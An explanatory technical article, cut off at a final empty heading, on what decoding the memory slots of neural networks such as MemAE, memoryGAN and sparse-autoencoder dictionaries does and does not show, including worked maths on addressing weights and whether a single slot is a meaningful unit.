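# Decoding the memory slots of neural networks: what the results do and do not show

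## Memory slots and how one is decoded

A memory slot is one vector, or list of numbers, in a table that a neural network reads from while it works. Some networks that produce images, video or text have such a table. People can't interpret the numbers directly, so researchers often pass a slot through the decoder, the part of the network that makes pictures or text, and look at the result. The decoded slot may show something recognisable, such as a handwritten nine. Whether this means that the slot stores a nine and that the network uses it to remember nines depends on how the memory is built, what the decoder adds, and what the network does with the slot in ordinary use.

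### Encoders, decoders and generators

A neural network is a program made largely of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to lower an error score on a set of examples. The network computes lists of numbers between its input and its output. A list that represents an input, or part of one, is called a latent vector.

An encoder turns an input into a latent vector, and a decoder turns a latent vector into an output, such as an image or a text. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. The latent vector is usually much shorter than the input, so the encoder has to keep what distinguishes one example from another and drop the rest. For example, the network for cybersecurity records in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reduces 120 numbers to 3, then expands them back to 120.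 The error score is the squared difference between the input $x$ and the output $\hat{x}$, written $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Squared-error training lowers this score over many examples.

Adversarial training works without an original to copy. The decoder, here called the generator, receives a latent vector (often random numbers) and produces an image. A second network scores real and generated images on how real they look. Training pushes the second network to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to produce images that the second network cannot tell from real ones. This penalizes the generator only for output that looks unlike the data, rather than for every pixel that differs from an original, as squared error does. Both kinds of model can have a memory. Kim, Kim and Kim (2018), in *Memorization Precedes Generation*, gave an adversarially trained model of clothing pictures a memory of 4,096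 slots.

### One read, step by step

Engineers use autoencoders to detect anomalies. They train one on normal data only and treat a large error in reproducing a new input as a sign that the input is abnormal. But an autoencoder sometimes reproduces abnormal inputs well too, so the method misses them. Gong and colleagues added a memory to address this problem. In their model, MemAE, the decoder receives a mixture of stored vectors, all learned from normal data, instead of the encoder's output.

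The memory is a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows. Each row $m_i$ is a slot, and in MemAE it has as many numbers as the encoder's output $z$. The cybersecurity network has 50 slots of 3 numbers each, and the handwritten-digit network has 100 slots.

1. The encoder turns the input into $z$, which serves as a query.
2. The network compares $z$ with every slot by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two vectors point the same way.
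3. A softmax turns these similarities into addressing weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$. It raises $e$ to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.
4. A step called hard shrinkage sets every weight at or below a small threshold to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one again.
5. The network adds up the slots in proportion to their weights. The sum is the read vector, and it goes to the decoder:

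$$\hat{z} = wM = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i.$$

Take a memory with three slots of two numbers each: $m_1 = (4, 0)$, $m_2 = (0, 5)$ and $m_3 = (-2, 10)$. Suppose that the weights for some input are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and leave shrinkage aside for the moment. Then

$$\hat{z} = 0.7\,(4,0) + 0.2\,(0,5) + 0.1\,(-2,10) = (2.6,\ 2.0).$$

The decoder receives (2.6, 2.0), which is not a row of the table. Shrinkage with a threshold of 0.15 removes the third slot, rescales the remaining weights to 7/9 and 2/9, and moves the read vector to about (3.1, 1.1). A threshold of 0.25 would leave only the first slot, with its weight rescaled to 1, and the decoder would receive exactly (4, 0).

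In MemAE, this is the only way a weight of 1 can arise. Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so before shrinkage one slot's weight can be at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times another's. In a memory of 100 slots, even a slot that matches the query perfectly while the other 99 point the opposite way gets just under 7% of the total weight. Gong and colleagues therefore limit each read to a few slots by using shrinkage, with a threshold between $1/N$ and $3/N$, and a training penalty for widely spread weights.

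### What it means to decode a slot

Decoding slot $i$ means feeding the row $m_i$ alone to the decoder $f_d$, which outputs $f_d(m_i)$. The network would give the same output if the weight of slot $i$ were 1 and every other weight were 0. Decoding a slot requires no input to the network, and neither the encoder nor the addressing step runs. In the example above, the decoder receives (4, 0) when the first slot is decoded, whereas it received (2.6, 2.0) from the read that weighted this slot most heavily.

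Gong and colleagues trained a memory on handwritten nines, then picked slots at random and decoded each one alone. They noted that MemAE usually reconstructs an image from several slots together. Li, Zhu and Zhang had already mapped the memory vectors of an image model to pictures in *Learning to Generate with Memory* (2016).

The definition fits best when the network picks one memory entry at a time. The model in *Variational Memory Addressing in Generative Models* (2017) does this, using a discrete address instead of blending weights. The definition is incomplete when a slot covers only part of the decoder's input. In Gong and colleagues' model for surveillance video, each of the 2,000 slots stands for one position in a grid of features, which corresponds to one sub-area of the clip. The decoder takes the whole grid, so anyone who decodes a single slot must first decide what to put in the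 other positions.

In many memories, a slot has two parts, a key and a value. The network compares the query with the keys and passes on a mixture of the values. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) built language models with millions of key-value pairs. Each read uses only the few pairs whose keys best match the query. The value is the part to decode, because the network uses the key only to select values. In MemAE, the same row is both key and value.

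### Fixed slots and written slots

The rows of MemAE's table are parameters. They are trained together with the encoder and the decoder, and each training example changes only the slots that have a non-zero weight in its read. The keys and values used by Berges and colleagues are parameters too. Because the slots are fixed after training, slot 12 has the same contents for every input, and a researcher can decode the table once and publish the pictures.

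Other networks write their slots anew for each input. Cetin, Erbach and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Video Generation with Slot Memory Addressed by Region Tokens*, describe such a memory, SMART, for generating long videos in which the camera comes back to places it has left. Frames arrive one after another. The position and direction of the camera determine which slot receives the content of each region of a frame, and the chosen slot blends the new content $v$ into its old value $H$:

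$$H \leftarrow e^{g} H + (1 - e^{g})\, v, \qquad g \le 0.$$

If $e^{g}$ is 0.25, the slot keeps a quarter of what it held and takes three quarters from the new frame. After a second write of the same strength, one sixteenth of the original remains. Slots that the camera does not select keep their values. In SMART, training fixes the rule for writing and the range of camera views each slot covers, but the content depends on the video. A decoded slot would be a picture of one table at one moment in one video.

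Some designs fall between the two. In the model from *Variational Memory Addressing in Generative Models*, a user can replace the table's contents and change its size without retraining the rest of the network.

### Whose decoder?

Either the model's own decoder or a separately trained reader can turn a slot into a picture or text. MemAE's decoder learned to produce pictures from mixtures of these slots, and it also produces the model's output in ordinary use. Researchers train a reader afterwards, on pairs of internal vectors and known inputs or descriptions, without changing the model. A reader can work where the model has no suitable decoder, but its output depends on this extra training, which did not shape the model's behavior.

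Even a model's own components can offer more than one way to decode its memory. SMART, for example, makes pictures in two stages. First, a read-out trained together with the slots turns a blend of them into a coarse draft of the requested view and an estimate of how reliable each part of the draft is. Then a video generator, trained later on top of the frozen memory, refines the draft and fills in what the memory could not supply. Both the draft and a frame of the finished video are loosely pictures "from the memory", but they can differ a good deal.

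### Where slot memories are in use

In 2026 researchers and companies are building slot memories into several kinds of system. In long video generation, SMART keeps places consistent, and *SlotMem* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for recurring characters, giving each a few slots that are updated as the story goes on. Agents that click and type their way through websites use written memories to draw on earlier tasks. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compresses each past sequence of screenshots and actions into eight vectors and places them in the input of a model whose own parameters stay frozen. *Mem-W* (2026) describes a similar interface. For language models, *Memorilla* (Leskovec, 2026) condenses the information relevant to a query from a whole document collection into 16 such vectors. Released language models also have large fixed tables. Qwen4-35B-A3B has one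 with 20.5 billion parameters (Kellogg, 2026, *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*), and DeepSeek-V4.1 has two that together take up 189 GiB (LMSYS, 2026, *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1*).

The tables in these last two models differ from MemAE's in how a read works. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Qwen4 reaches "City" in "New York City", it takes the last two tokens and the last three and runs each group through eight hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a piece of text into a row number. That gives sixteen rows of 128 numbers. The model joins them end to end into one vector of 2,048 numbers, where MemAE would have averaged them. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) gives the general form: the text alone determines the addresses $A(x)$, the model concatenates the rows it finds there into $e(x)$, and a further operation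 $\mathcal{R}$, which may include learned gates, adds the result to the model's current internal vector $h$:

$$h' = h + \mathcal{R}(h, e(x)).$$

A single row is one sixteenth of a read, and the model never compares it with a query. A language model of this kind also has no decoder that turns a row into text, so reading its memory requires other methods.

### From a recognisable output to an understanding of the memory

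Gong and colleagues present their decoded nines under the heading "What the memory learns" and conclude that the slots record typical patterns of the training data. Many readers would conclude the same from the pictures. The full inference has an observation, three premises and a conclusion.

- **Observation.** The decoded slot is recognisable.
- **Premise 1.** The slot is a unit of its own.
- **Premise 2.** The content of the output was in the slot.
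- **Premise 3.** The model uses that content.
- **Conclusion.** We understand what the memory does.

Premise 1 is that a row stands for something by itself, as a dictionary entry does. In the worked example, the decoder received a mixture, (2.6, 2.0), in ordinary use, and received the row (4, 0) only when somebody decoded the first slot. The alternative to Premise 1 is that a row's effect depends on what the network mixes it with.

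Premise 2 is that the content the viewer recognises in the decoded image comes from the slot. But a decoder returns an image for any vector of the right length, and training gives it a prior, which is information about what outputs typically look like. The prior contributes to the image whatever vector the decoder receives. MemAE's decoder for nines was trained only on nines. If a decoded slot looks like a nine with a long straight tail, the nine and the tail may each come from the slot $m_i$ or the decoder $f_d$.

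A slot can hold content that has no effect on what the model does. The addressing step may never select the slot, or the network may read it often but depend on a different feature from the one a person notices in the picture. Premise 3 excludes both possibilities. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction in the design of their screen-operating agent, where separate components control what is kept when information is compressed into the memory, which part of the memory the agent can access at a given step, and whether the memory is used in the decision at all.

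## What decoded slots look like in image models

The main pictures of decoded slots come from three image models published between 2016 and 2019. Two of them were trained on unlabeled images, yet many of their slots decoded to a particular digit or garment. Models from 2025 and 2026 have stronger generators, but several of the papers on them show something other than a decoded slot.

### Sketches of digits (2016)

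*Learning to Generate with Memory* describes a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can also produce new images from random numbers. Li, Zhu and Zhang trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Two layers between the random numbers and the pixels each have a memory, with 100 slots in total. Each of these layers computes a vector $h_g$ from the layer above, uses it to read a vector $h_m$ from its memory, and combines the two. The slots therefore supplement a vector that the network already has, whereas MemAE's decoder receives only the read vector.

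Li, Zhu and Zhang found their main model hard to visualize, so they built a simpler variant for the pictures. In the main model, the combining step multiplies numbers from $h_g$ and $h_m$ together and puts some of the results through another nonlinear function. Each addressing weight can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of the others, so many slots can be fully active at once. The simpler variant gets its weights from a softmax and adds the two vectors, $h = h_g + h_m$.

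The simplification lowered the model's score only slightly. Such models are usually scored by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability they give to a test image, where higher is better. The main model reached −84.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the simplified variant −84.68, and the same network without a memory −85.67, so the variant kept nearly four fifths of the improvement. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because a network without memory but with about as many parameters as the main model scored −85.69.

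Li, Zhu and Zhang averaged the addressing weights over the test images of each digit and chose the three slots with the highest averages. For each slot, they set $h_g$ to zero, replaced $h_m$ with the slot, and ran the rest of the network. This gave 30 pictures, three for each digit. Most show a blurry sketch of the digit the slot was chosen for, or a blend of similar digits, in different handwriting styles. Some slots are used for several digits, such as 4, 7 and 9. The few less meaningful pictures come from slots with average weights below about 0.08. The top three slots for fours had average weights of 0.34, 0.30 and 0.07.

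This is better evidence than a recognisable picture alone, because the addressing weights and the pictures are separate observations that agree. A slot that the network uses for fours tends to decode to something like a four, even though the model was never given the labels. The link between low weight and poor pictures is also evidence that the decoder doesn't draw a good digit from every input, though it rests on a few pictures out of 30.

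Two things weaken the result. One is that the pictures come from the variant, and the main model has no slot pictures at all. For the main model there are only the addressing weights, in which Li, Zhu and Zhang saw a vertical stroke shared by 1, 4, 7 and 9 in one layer and a semicircle shared by 3, 5 and 8 in the other. The other is the zero. In the additive design, Li, Zhu and Zhang describe the memory as holding the difference between the target vector and $h_g$. With $h_g$ set to zero, the picture shows a correction without the thing it corrects. (They also ran the opposite test, disabling the memory and keeping $h_g$.)

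### Clothes from a slot and random noise (2018)

The adversarially trained model in *Memorization Precedes Generation*, memoryGAN, keeps its memory in the second network, which distinguishes real images from generated ones. This network turns an image $x$ into a code $\mu(x)$, which is a unit vector. For the clothing pictures, each slot has a key $K_i$ of 256 numbers, a value that marks it as a slot for real (1) or generated (0) images, and a running count of the images it has absorbed.

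Together the slots form a mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters. Each key is the center of one cluster. The probability that image $x$ belongs to slot $i$ is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, K_i \cdot \mu(x))\; p(i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\kappa\, K_j \cdot \mu(x))\; p(j)}.$$

Here $K_i \cdot \mu(x)$ measures how closely the image's code matches the key, $p(i)$ is the slot's share of the total count, and $\kappa$, which sets how tight the clusters are, is fixed at 1. Training moves the keys of each image's best-matching slots toward the image's code, in proportion to these probabilities. If no suitable slot exists, the code overwrites the oldest slot. A key is therefore roughly an average of the codes of similar images.

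To make an image, the model picks a slot for real images at random, favoring those with high counts. It joins the slot's key to a short vector $z$ of random noise and passes both to the generator. The value is a single bit here, so the key is the part to decode. Each new $z$ gives another image, so one slot can be decoded into many images.

To explore these families, Kim, Kim and Kim held one slot fixed and generated 64 images while gradually changing $z$. Some slots gave nearly the same picture every time, and others gave one class of item in varying styles. In a model of chairs, slots differed in the chair's shape, color and angle, and one slot produced unrealistic chairs as the back rotated. This method is more careful than looking at a single picture. Whatever changes across the 64 images can't come from the slot alone, so only the features that stay constant are candidates for its content.

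The best-known demonstration uses one clothing image as a query. Kim, Kim and Kim picked nine slots at random, plotted the probability of each given the query, and generated one image from each slot's key and a random $z$. The slots with the highest probabilities produced items of the same class as the query and similar in shape or color, so the decoded images agreed with the matching probabilities, as in the 2016 study.

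However, the agreement is partly a product of training. One term in the training objective rewards the generator when the code of its image lines up with the key it was given. This encourages the generator to use the key, which helps decoded pictures reflect their slots, but it also means that the model was trained to produce the match seen in the demonstration. The probabilities are also less selective than they may look. With $\kappa = 1$, the matching term can vary by at most a factor of 7.4, the same limit as for MemAE's weights before shrinkage. Any further difference comes from the counts, which are the same for every query.

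Removing the memory lowered the images' inception score, which is computed with a separate classifier and is high when images are both recognisable and varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, memoryGAN scored 8.04, compared with 6.39 when the generator no longer received a slot and 5.35 without any memory. On the clothing pictures, the corresponding scores were 6.39, 6.02 and 5.82, with uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.3. Giving the generator a slot therefore clearly helped on the photographs, but it is doubtful whether it helped on the clothing dataset, which supplied the nine slot pictures. Kim, Kim and Kim add that a single slot sometimes covers similar-looking images from different classes, which they suspect is a major cause of failed images. They write that a significant proportion of slots hold one class, but give no count.

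### Noisy nines (2019)

MemAE's pictures are the simplest of the three because its decoder takes only a slot as input. Gong and colleagues decoded nines from single slots, which were also learned from MNIST. The nines are blurry and noisy, and their shapes differ. Gong and colleagues attribute the noise to ordinary reads mixing slots. That is plausible, since a single slot is an unusual input for this decoder, but they did not test it. They could have decoded mixtures of two, three and five slots to see when the noise disappears.

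They also showed the decoder's output from a full read. A model trained on fives received a nine and returned a five whose shape resembled the nine's. This shows the memory working as intended, with the decoder receiving a full read, the kind of input it was trained on, but it doesn't show anything about any one slot.

The detection results support the memory as a whole. On MNIST, Gong and colleagues set up ten tasks, each treating a different digit as normal and the other digits as anomalies. They did the same with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They scored each model by AUROC, which here measures how well the reconstruction error separates normal from abnormal inputs (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). The last three rows show results on collections of surveillance video.

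| Data | Plain autoencoder | Memory without sparse addressing | MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| UCSD-Ped2 | 91.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| CUHK Avenue | 81.0% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 69.7% | 68.8% | 71.2% |

The middle column comes from a version without the shrinkage step or the training penalty on widely spread weights. This version already has most of the gain on the two image datasets. But without shrinkage, every read on MNIST blends all 100 slots. A memory that never reads a slot on its own can therefore achieve most of the MNIST improvement, so that improvement isn't evidence that each slot holds a separate pattern. Sparse addressing matters more on the videos.

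The gain also depends on the data. *Improving Unsupervised Anomaly Localization by Applying Multi-Scale Memories to Autoencoders* (Yang, Xiang and Zhang, 2020) tested MemAE on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of industrial products and surfaces with defects such as scratches and dents. The task was to mark the defective region. MemAE averaged 0.761 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a plain autoencoder averaged 0.790. MemAE did better on toothbrushes (0.929 against 0.822) and much worse on tiles (0.588 against 0.897). Yang and colleagues argue that combinations of a limited number of slots can't reproduce the full variety of normal images, so the model makes errors on intact regions too. Their own version has a separate memory for each of five image scales and averaged 0.777, still below the plain autoencoder.

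### Newer generators that use one slot at a time

Some recent diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps, receive exactly one slot in ordinary use. This removes the mismatch that may have made MemAE's nines noisy. *Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) adds a table of learned vectors to such a model. In training, each image is matched to the vector nearest to its own code, and the network uses that vector at every cleaning step. A penalty on similar vectors keeps the table varied. To generate an image without an input image, the model picks a vector at random and starts from fresh noise. Its ordinary output is therefore a decoded slot in the same sense as memoryGAN's, one of a family of images that the slot can produce.

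*GMem* (2024) applies this to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Its table holds descriptions of images computed by an existing vision network and stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator receives one row plus noise. At 256 by 256 pixels, the model's images reached a Fréchet inception distance of 1.53, where lower means closer to the statistics of real photographs. A single slot can therefore produce a realistic picture, far more detailed than the blurry digits of 2016. But the slots in *GMem* encode images from the start, so nobody has to discover what they represent. Because the generator can come to depend too heavily on a row used at full strength, training blanks out part of the row at random, for example 256 of 512 numbers, so that the generator learns to produce a good image from an incomplete row.

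In many other current designs, a decoded slot is not a picture. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) describes how vector-quantized image generators, which also keep a learned table, use it. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, for instance 16 by 16, and the model replaces each vector with the nearest row of the table. The decoder needs the whole grid, so a single row is only one piece of an image, as in MemAE's video model. The vision model *PRISM* (2026) decodes its stored prototypes into internal vectors that help it handle partly hidden objects, but people can't view those vectors. *Memory-Augmented Dual-Decoder Networks for Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a successor to MemAE that also reconstructs internal features, in this case those of another network. To examine the memory, the paper plots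 how heavily the model uses each slot for carpets and for hazelnuts.

The 2019 method is still used most directly outside images. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) detects anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings. After training, a network called the explainer decodes each learned prototype into a curve. When a new series arrives, the system finds the nearest prototype and displays its curve as a typical example of the normal or abnormal pattern. The decoded slot is part of the product, and users see it next to an alert as an explanation.

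### Showing the training image instead (2026)

Another way to make a memory visible is to record where its contents came from. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) does this with parts of images. It takes the most informative patch of a test photograph and shows the nearest entries in memory. For photographs of cars or ships, these entries are matching parts of other cars or ships.

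Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, do it with whole images and make the strongest claims for the result. They pick 2,000 training images at random, and the encoder turns each into a visual vector. A second vector stands for the image's class. These pairs are the memory. A new image's code $h$ then goes through 24 rounds of refinement, which update a visual state $z_x$ and a class state $z_y$:

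$$z_x \leftarrow \sigma(0.05\,h + 0.90\,z_x + 0.05\,M_x c), \qquad z_y \leftarrow \sigma(0.95\,z_y + 0.05\,M_y c).$$

The network reads $M_x c$ from the visual vectors and $M_y c$ from the class vectors, using addressing weights $c$ that it recomputes each round. The function $\sigma$ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. A decoder reconstructs the image from $z_x$, and a classifier predicts the image's class from $z_y$. The system displays the three training images with the highest weights as the explanation and never decodes a slot.

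Showing the original photograph avoids blur and prevents a decoder from adding details that weren't there. The benefit is large on harder data. Kim and Ha compared their network with ProtoVAE, a 2022 model that decodes its learned prototypes. ProtoVAE's pictures work well on MNIST but are blurry on CIFAR-10, and Kim and Ha left it out of the tests on bird species and skin lesions because its pictures were uninformative there. But a photograph also shows details that the encoder may have dropped when it made the vector.

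Kim and Ha argue that their displayed images are valid explanations because one refined memory state serves both reconstruction and classification, so the images that contribute most should hold what matters about the input. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- **Visual similarity.** On two measures designed to track human judgments of similarity, the displayed images were on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best competing method.
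- **Finer classes.** They trained the network on 20 broad classes, such as trees, and checked whether the top image also matched the input's hidden subclass, such as pine. It did in 39.9% of cases, against 19.5% for the best competitor. Each broad class has five subclasses, so a method that always found the right broad class and then guessed would score 20%.
- **Shared information.** A statistical estimate of how much the displayed images reveal about the input was highest for their network on four of five datasets. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's decoded prototypes did better.

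These tests measure whether the displayed images resemble the input, and a good image search engine would also pass them. An explanation also has to show what the prediction depended on. Kim and Ha did not test whether removing or replacing the displayed images changed the predicted class, and they list the lack of a study with human viewers as a limitation. Their own comparisons also weaken the argument from reconstruction. Training without the reconstruction objective left the similarity scores practically unchanged. Raising the number of stored images from 200 to 5,000 made the displayed images more similar to the input, but accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 96.7%.

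The update rule makes the displayed images contribute to the prediction by construction, which is better evidence of their role than the similarity scores provide. The class state $z_y$ consists entirely of class vectors from memory, mixed by the addressing weights, so the classification is close to a weighted vote among stored images. Training also pushes the weights to concentrate on about three of these images. It is still unknown which visible features of the images determine their weights. The visual state, by contrast, adds the input's own code and the memory read in equal shares in each round, so a good reconstruction could depend heavily on the input's code, which bypasses the memory.

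### Few pictures of easy data

The three early studies published few slot pictures. Li, Zhu and Zhang showed at most 30 of 100 slots, and fewer if some slots appear under several digits. The query demonstration for memoryGAN covers nine of 4,096. Gong and colleagues showed a few of 100. None of the three studies reports how many slots in its full table give a recognisable picture, though counting them would have taken little extra work.

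The data were also about as easy as image data get, with small gray pictures of one centered object. Gong and colleagues say they chose MNIST for the slot pictures because its patterns are easy to identify. They also trained a 500-slot memory on CIFAR-10, where the detector did little better than chance, but they published no slots from it. ProtoVAE's blurry results suggest that decoded CIFAR-10 slots would have been hard to read.

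Finally, the researchers judged the slots by eye. Li, Zhu and Zhang asked several volunteers to vote on which of their model's randomly generated images were unclear or meaningless, but did not ask them about the slot pictures. Judgment by eye is better evidence when the picture could have come out wrong. In the 2016 study, a slot that the network used for fours could have decoded to a zero, but such mismatches mostly did not happen. MemAE's memory was trained only on nines, and the people interpreting its blurry shapes had also seen only nines, so their judgment is weaker evidence.

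## Is a single slot a meaningful unit?

In most slot memories, the decoder normally receives a mixture of slots. Two different tables of slots can supply the same mixtures. The model then behaves identically with either table, even though the decoded slots differ. So good outputs from the whole model don't establish Premise 1, that a slot is a unit of its own.

### Two tables with the same reads

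Let $M$ be a table with $N$ rows, and let $A$ be any $N \times N$ matrix that has an inverse, $A^{-1}$. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ and then by $A$ changes nothing, so

$$wM = (wA^{-1})(AM).$$

The right-hand side is a read from a different table, $AM$, with different weights, $wA^{-1}$. Each row of the new table is a mixture of the old rows. The decoder receives the same read vector in both cases, so its output and the training error are the same.

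Take a memory in which each slot is a single number. Suppose that every code the decoder receives in training lies between 2 and 3, and that the number controls the slant of a handwritten nine, from upright at 2 to leaning at 3. Slots of 2 and 3 can produce all these codes. For example, 2.4 is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3. Slots of 0 and 5 can produce them as well, since 2.4 is also 0.52 × 0 + 0.48 × 5. The matrix that turns the first table into the second is

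$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Decoding the slots 2 and 3 gives an upright nine and a leaning nine, both of which resemble training images. The decoder was never trained on 0 and 5, so decoding them could give noise or a clean nine with a slant that no training image had. The reads and the error score are the same for both tables, so a researcher can't use them to determine which one the network has.

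### Constraints on the weights and the slots

Real memories restrict the weights, the slots or both, which rules out some re-mixings. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that all approximate a table of data by weights multiplied by learned rows. The methods differ in their constraints. For instance, k-means clustering gives each item exactly one row, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both the weights and the rows. For two slots and codes between 2 and 3, the main constraints have the following effects.

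| Constraint | Pairs of slots that can produce every code |
|---|---|
| None | Any pair except two zeros |
| Weights sum to one | Any two different numbers. Slots of 2.4 and 2.6 reach 3 with weights of −2 and 3 |
| Weights sum to one and are never negative | One slot at or below 2 and the other at or above 3 |
| The same, and each slot is an average of data points | Only 2 and 3 |
| Each read uses one slot | None. If the codes are evenly spread, 2.25 and 2.75 give the smallest squared error |

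MemAE's weights follow the rule in the third row. They keep every read inside the convex hull of the slots, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The slots must therefore surround the codes, but they can lie far outside them. (The designers of MEMGAN, an adversarially trained anomaly detector, claim that its slots are corners of the data region.)

Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, adds an outer limit. As Fel and colleagues describe it, each data point is a weighted average of archetypes, and each archetype is itself a weighted average of data points. This gives the fourth row of the table. In more dimensions, the answer is unique if the data fill a shape with as many corners as there are slots, such as a square when there are four slots. But if the data fill a disc and there are three slots, the best triangle can be rotated to any angle,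 which changes the slots but not the error.

In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave conditions under which a non-negative factorisation is unique, apart from the order and scale of its parts. The images must be built from parts that vary independently, every combination of the parts' positions must occur, and each part in each position must light up some pixel that nothing else lights up. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions. The theorem does not apply to MemAE in any case, because MemAE's slots may contain negative numbers.

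MemAE also computes its weights from the slots themselves, so a re-mixed table works with the same encoder only if the softmax, applied to the new rows, gives $wA^{-1}$. Reordering the slots meets this condition, but an arbitrary $A$ generally does not. The one-number example also fails, because 2 and 3 point in the same direction and cosine similarity can't distinguish them. This restriction is the best reason to doubt that re-mixing matters for MemAE. However, MemAE trains the encoder and decoder together with the table, so another training run could still produce different slots and an encoder that works with them.

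### Whether learned rows agree between runs

If slots are units in the data rather than accidents of one training run, a second run should find roughly the same ones. Gong and colleagues averaged MemAE's detection scores on cybersecurity records over 20 runs but did not compare the slots from different runs. The closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite another model's internal vectors as combinations of a few rows from a learned table, called a dictionary. A dictionary row corresponds to a slot, and its activation to an addressing weight, though the activations need not sum to one.

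Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on several vision models, four times each, changing only the random seed. They paired the rows of two dictionaries so as to make the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. A score of 1 means that the runs found the same rows. For the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 rows of which about a tenth were active at a time, they obtained these results:

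| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation reproduced ($R^2$) | Distance of rows from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.551 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.060 |

The standard sparse autoencoder reproduced the data well on every run, but its rows differed substantially from run to run. We would expect this from the re-mixing argument, and it happened even though the reads were sparse. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that about half the rows survive from one run to the next and the rest are new, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that most rows come back in altered form. The rows also lay far from real data, as did the slots at 0 and 5.

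Their archetypal version builds the dictionary $D$ from 32,000 cluster centers $C$ of the data:

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The entries of $W$ are non-negative and each row sums to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centers. The correction $\Lambda$ allows small departures from these averages. This raised agreement to 0.927 with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of that agreement may come from the procedure itself. The published pseudocode starts each dictionary row at one of the centers, so runs with the same centers also share a starting point.

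Agreement alone wouldn't show that the rows are the right ones, so the paper includes a test with known units. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, gave each dictionary as many rows as there were objects in the set, and checked whether the activation of a single row could reveal each object's presence. With DINOv2, accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed archetypal version and 81.4% for the standard one. The second figure is weak, since always answering "absent" scores 80% with a set of 20 objects. The constraint on the rows therefore seems to have helped recover real units, at least in artificial images with a known number of objects.

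### How much weight one MemAE slot can have

MemAE's sparse reads might still make its slots separate units. But before shrinkage, the limit of $e^2$ on the ratio between two weights keeps any slot in a memory of 100 below about 7%. For $N$ slots, the largest possible weight is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{e}{e + (N-1)e^{-1}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + N - 1}.$$

If the other slots are at right angles to the query, a perfectly matching slot gets a weight of only $e/(e + N - 1)$.

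| Slots | Largest possible weight | Weight if the others are at right angles | Shrinkage threshold, $1/N$ to $3/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (digits) | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1% to 3% |
| 500 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | 0.54% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| 2,000 (video) | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.05% to 0.15% |

Only shrinkage can produce a read from one slot alone, and whether it does depends heavily on the threshold. In the right-angle case with 100 slots, a threshold of 1% removes the 99 non-matching slots, which have weights just under 1%, and rescales the matching slot from 2.7% to 100%. A threshold of 3% removes every slot.

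Shrinkage also does not guarantee that few slots remain. The average weight is always $1/N$, so a threshold of $1/N$ keeps every slot with an above-average weight. That can easily be close to half the table, and in an extreme case 99 slots out of 100. With a threshold of $3/N$, the limit on the ratio of weights means that at most 22 of 100 slots can remain. The training penalty on widely spread weights reduces the number further, but Gong and colleagues do not report how many slots a typical read uses.

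The equations also imply that a MemAE image model with a threshold of $3/N$ can work only if some of its slots contain negative numbers. MemAE's image encoder ends with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so such slots would lie outside the region of the codes. If the slots had no negative numbers either, no cosine similarity could fall below zero, and the right-angle column would give the largest possible weights. These are below $3/N$ for a memory of any size, so the threshold would delete every slot on every read.

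Gong and colleagues released code and trained models, but the code may not follow these equations. At least one public copy of the memory module uses a plain dot product instead of cosine similarity, so the lengths of the vectors count as well as their directions, and the 7% limit no longer applies. If one slot's dot product with the query exceeds every other slot's by 10, its weight before shrinkage is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times any other's. That copy's default threshold is 0.0025, which for the 2,000-slot video memory is $5/N$ and above the range in the paper. The copy also has an option that the paper doesn't describe, so somebody may have modified it, and we can't tell from it which formula produced the published nines. Anyone with the trained models could find out how many slots each read uses in practice by counting those with nonzero weight after shrinkage.

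### Slots that become copies of one another

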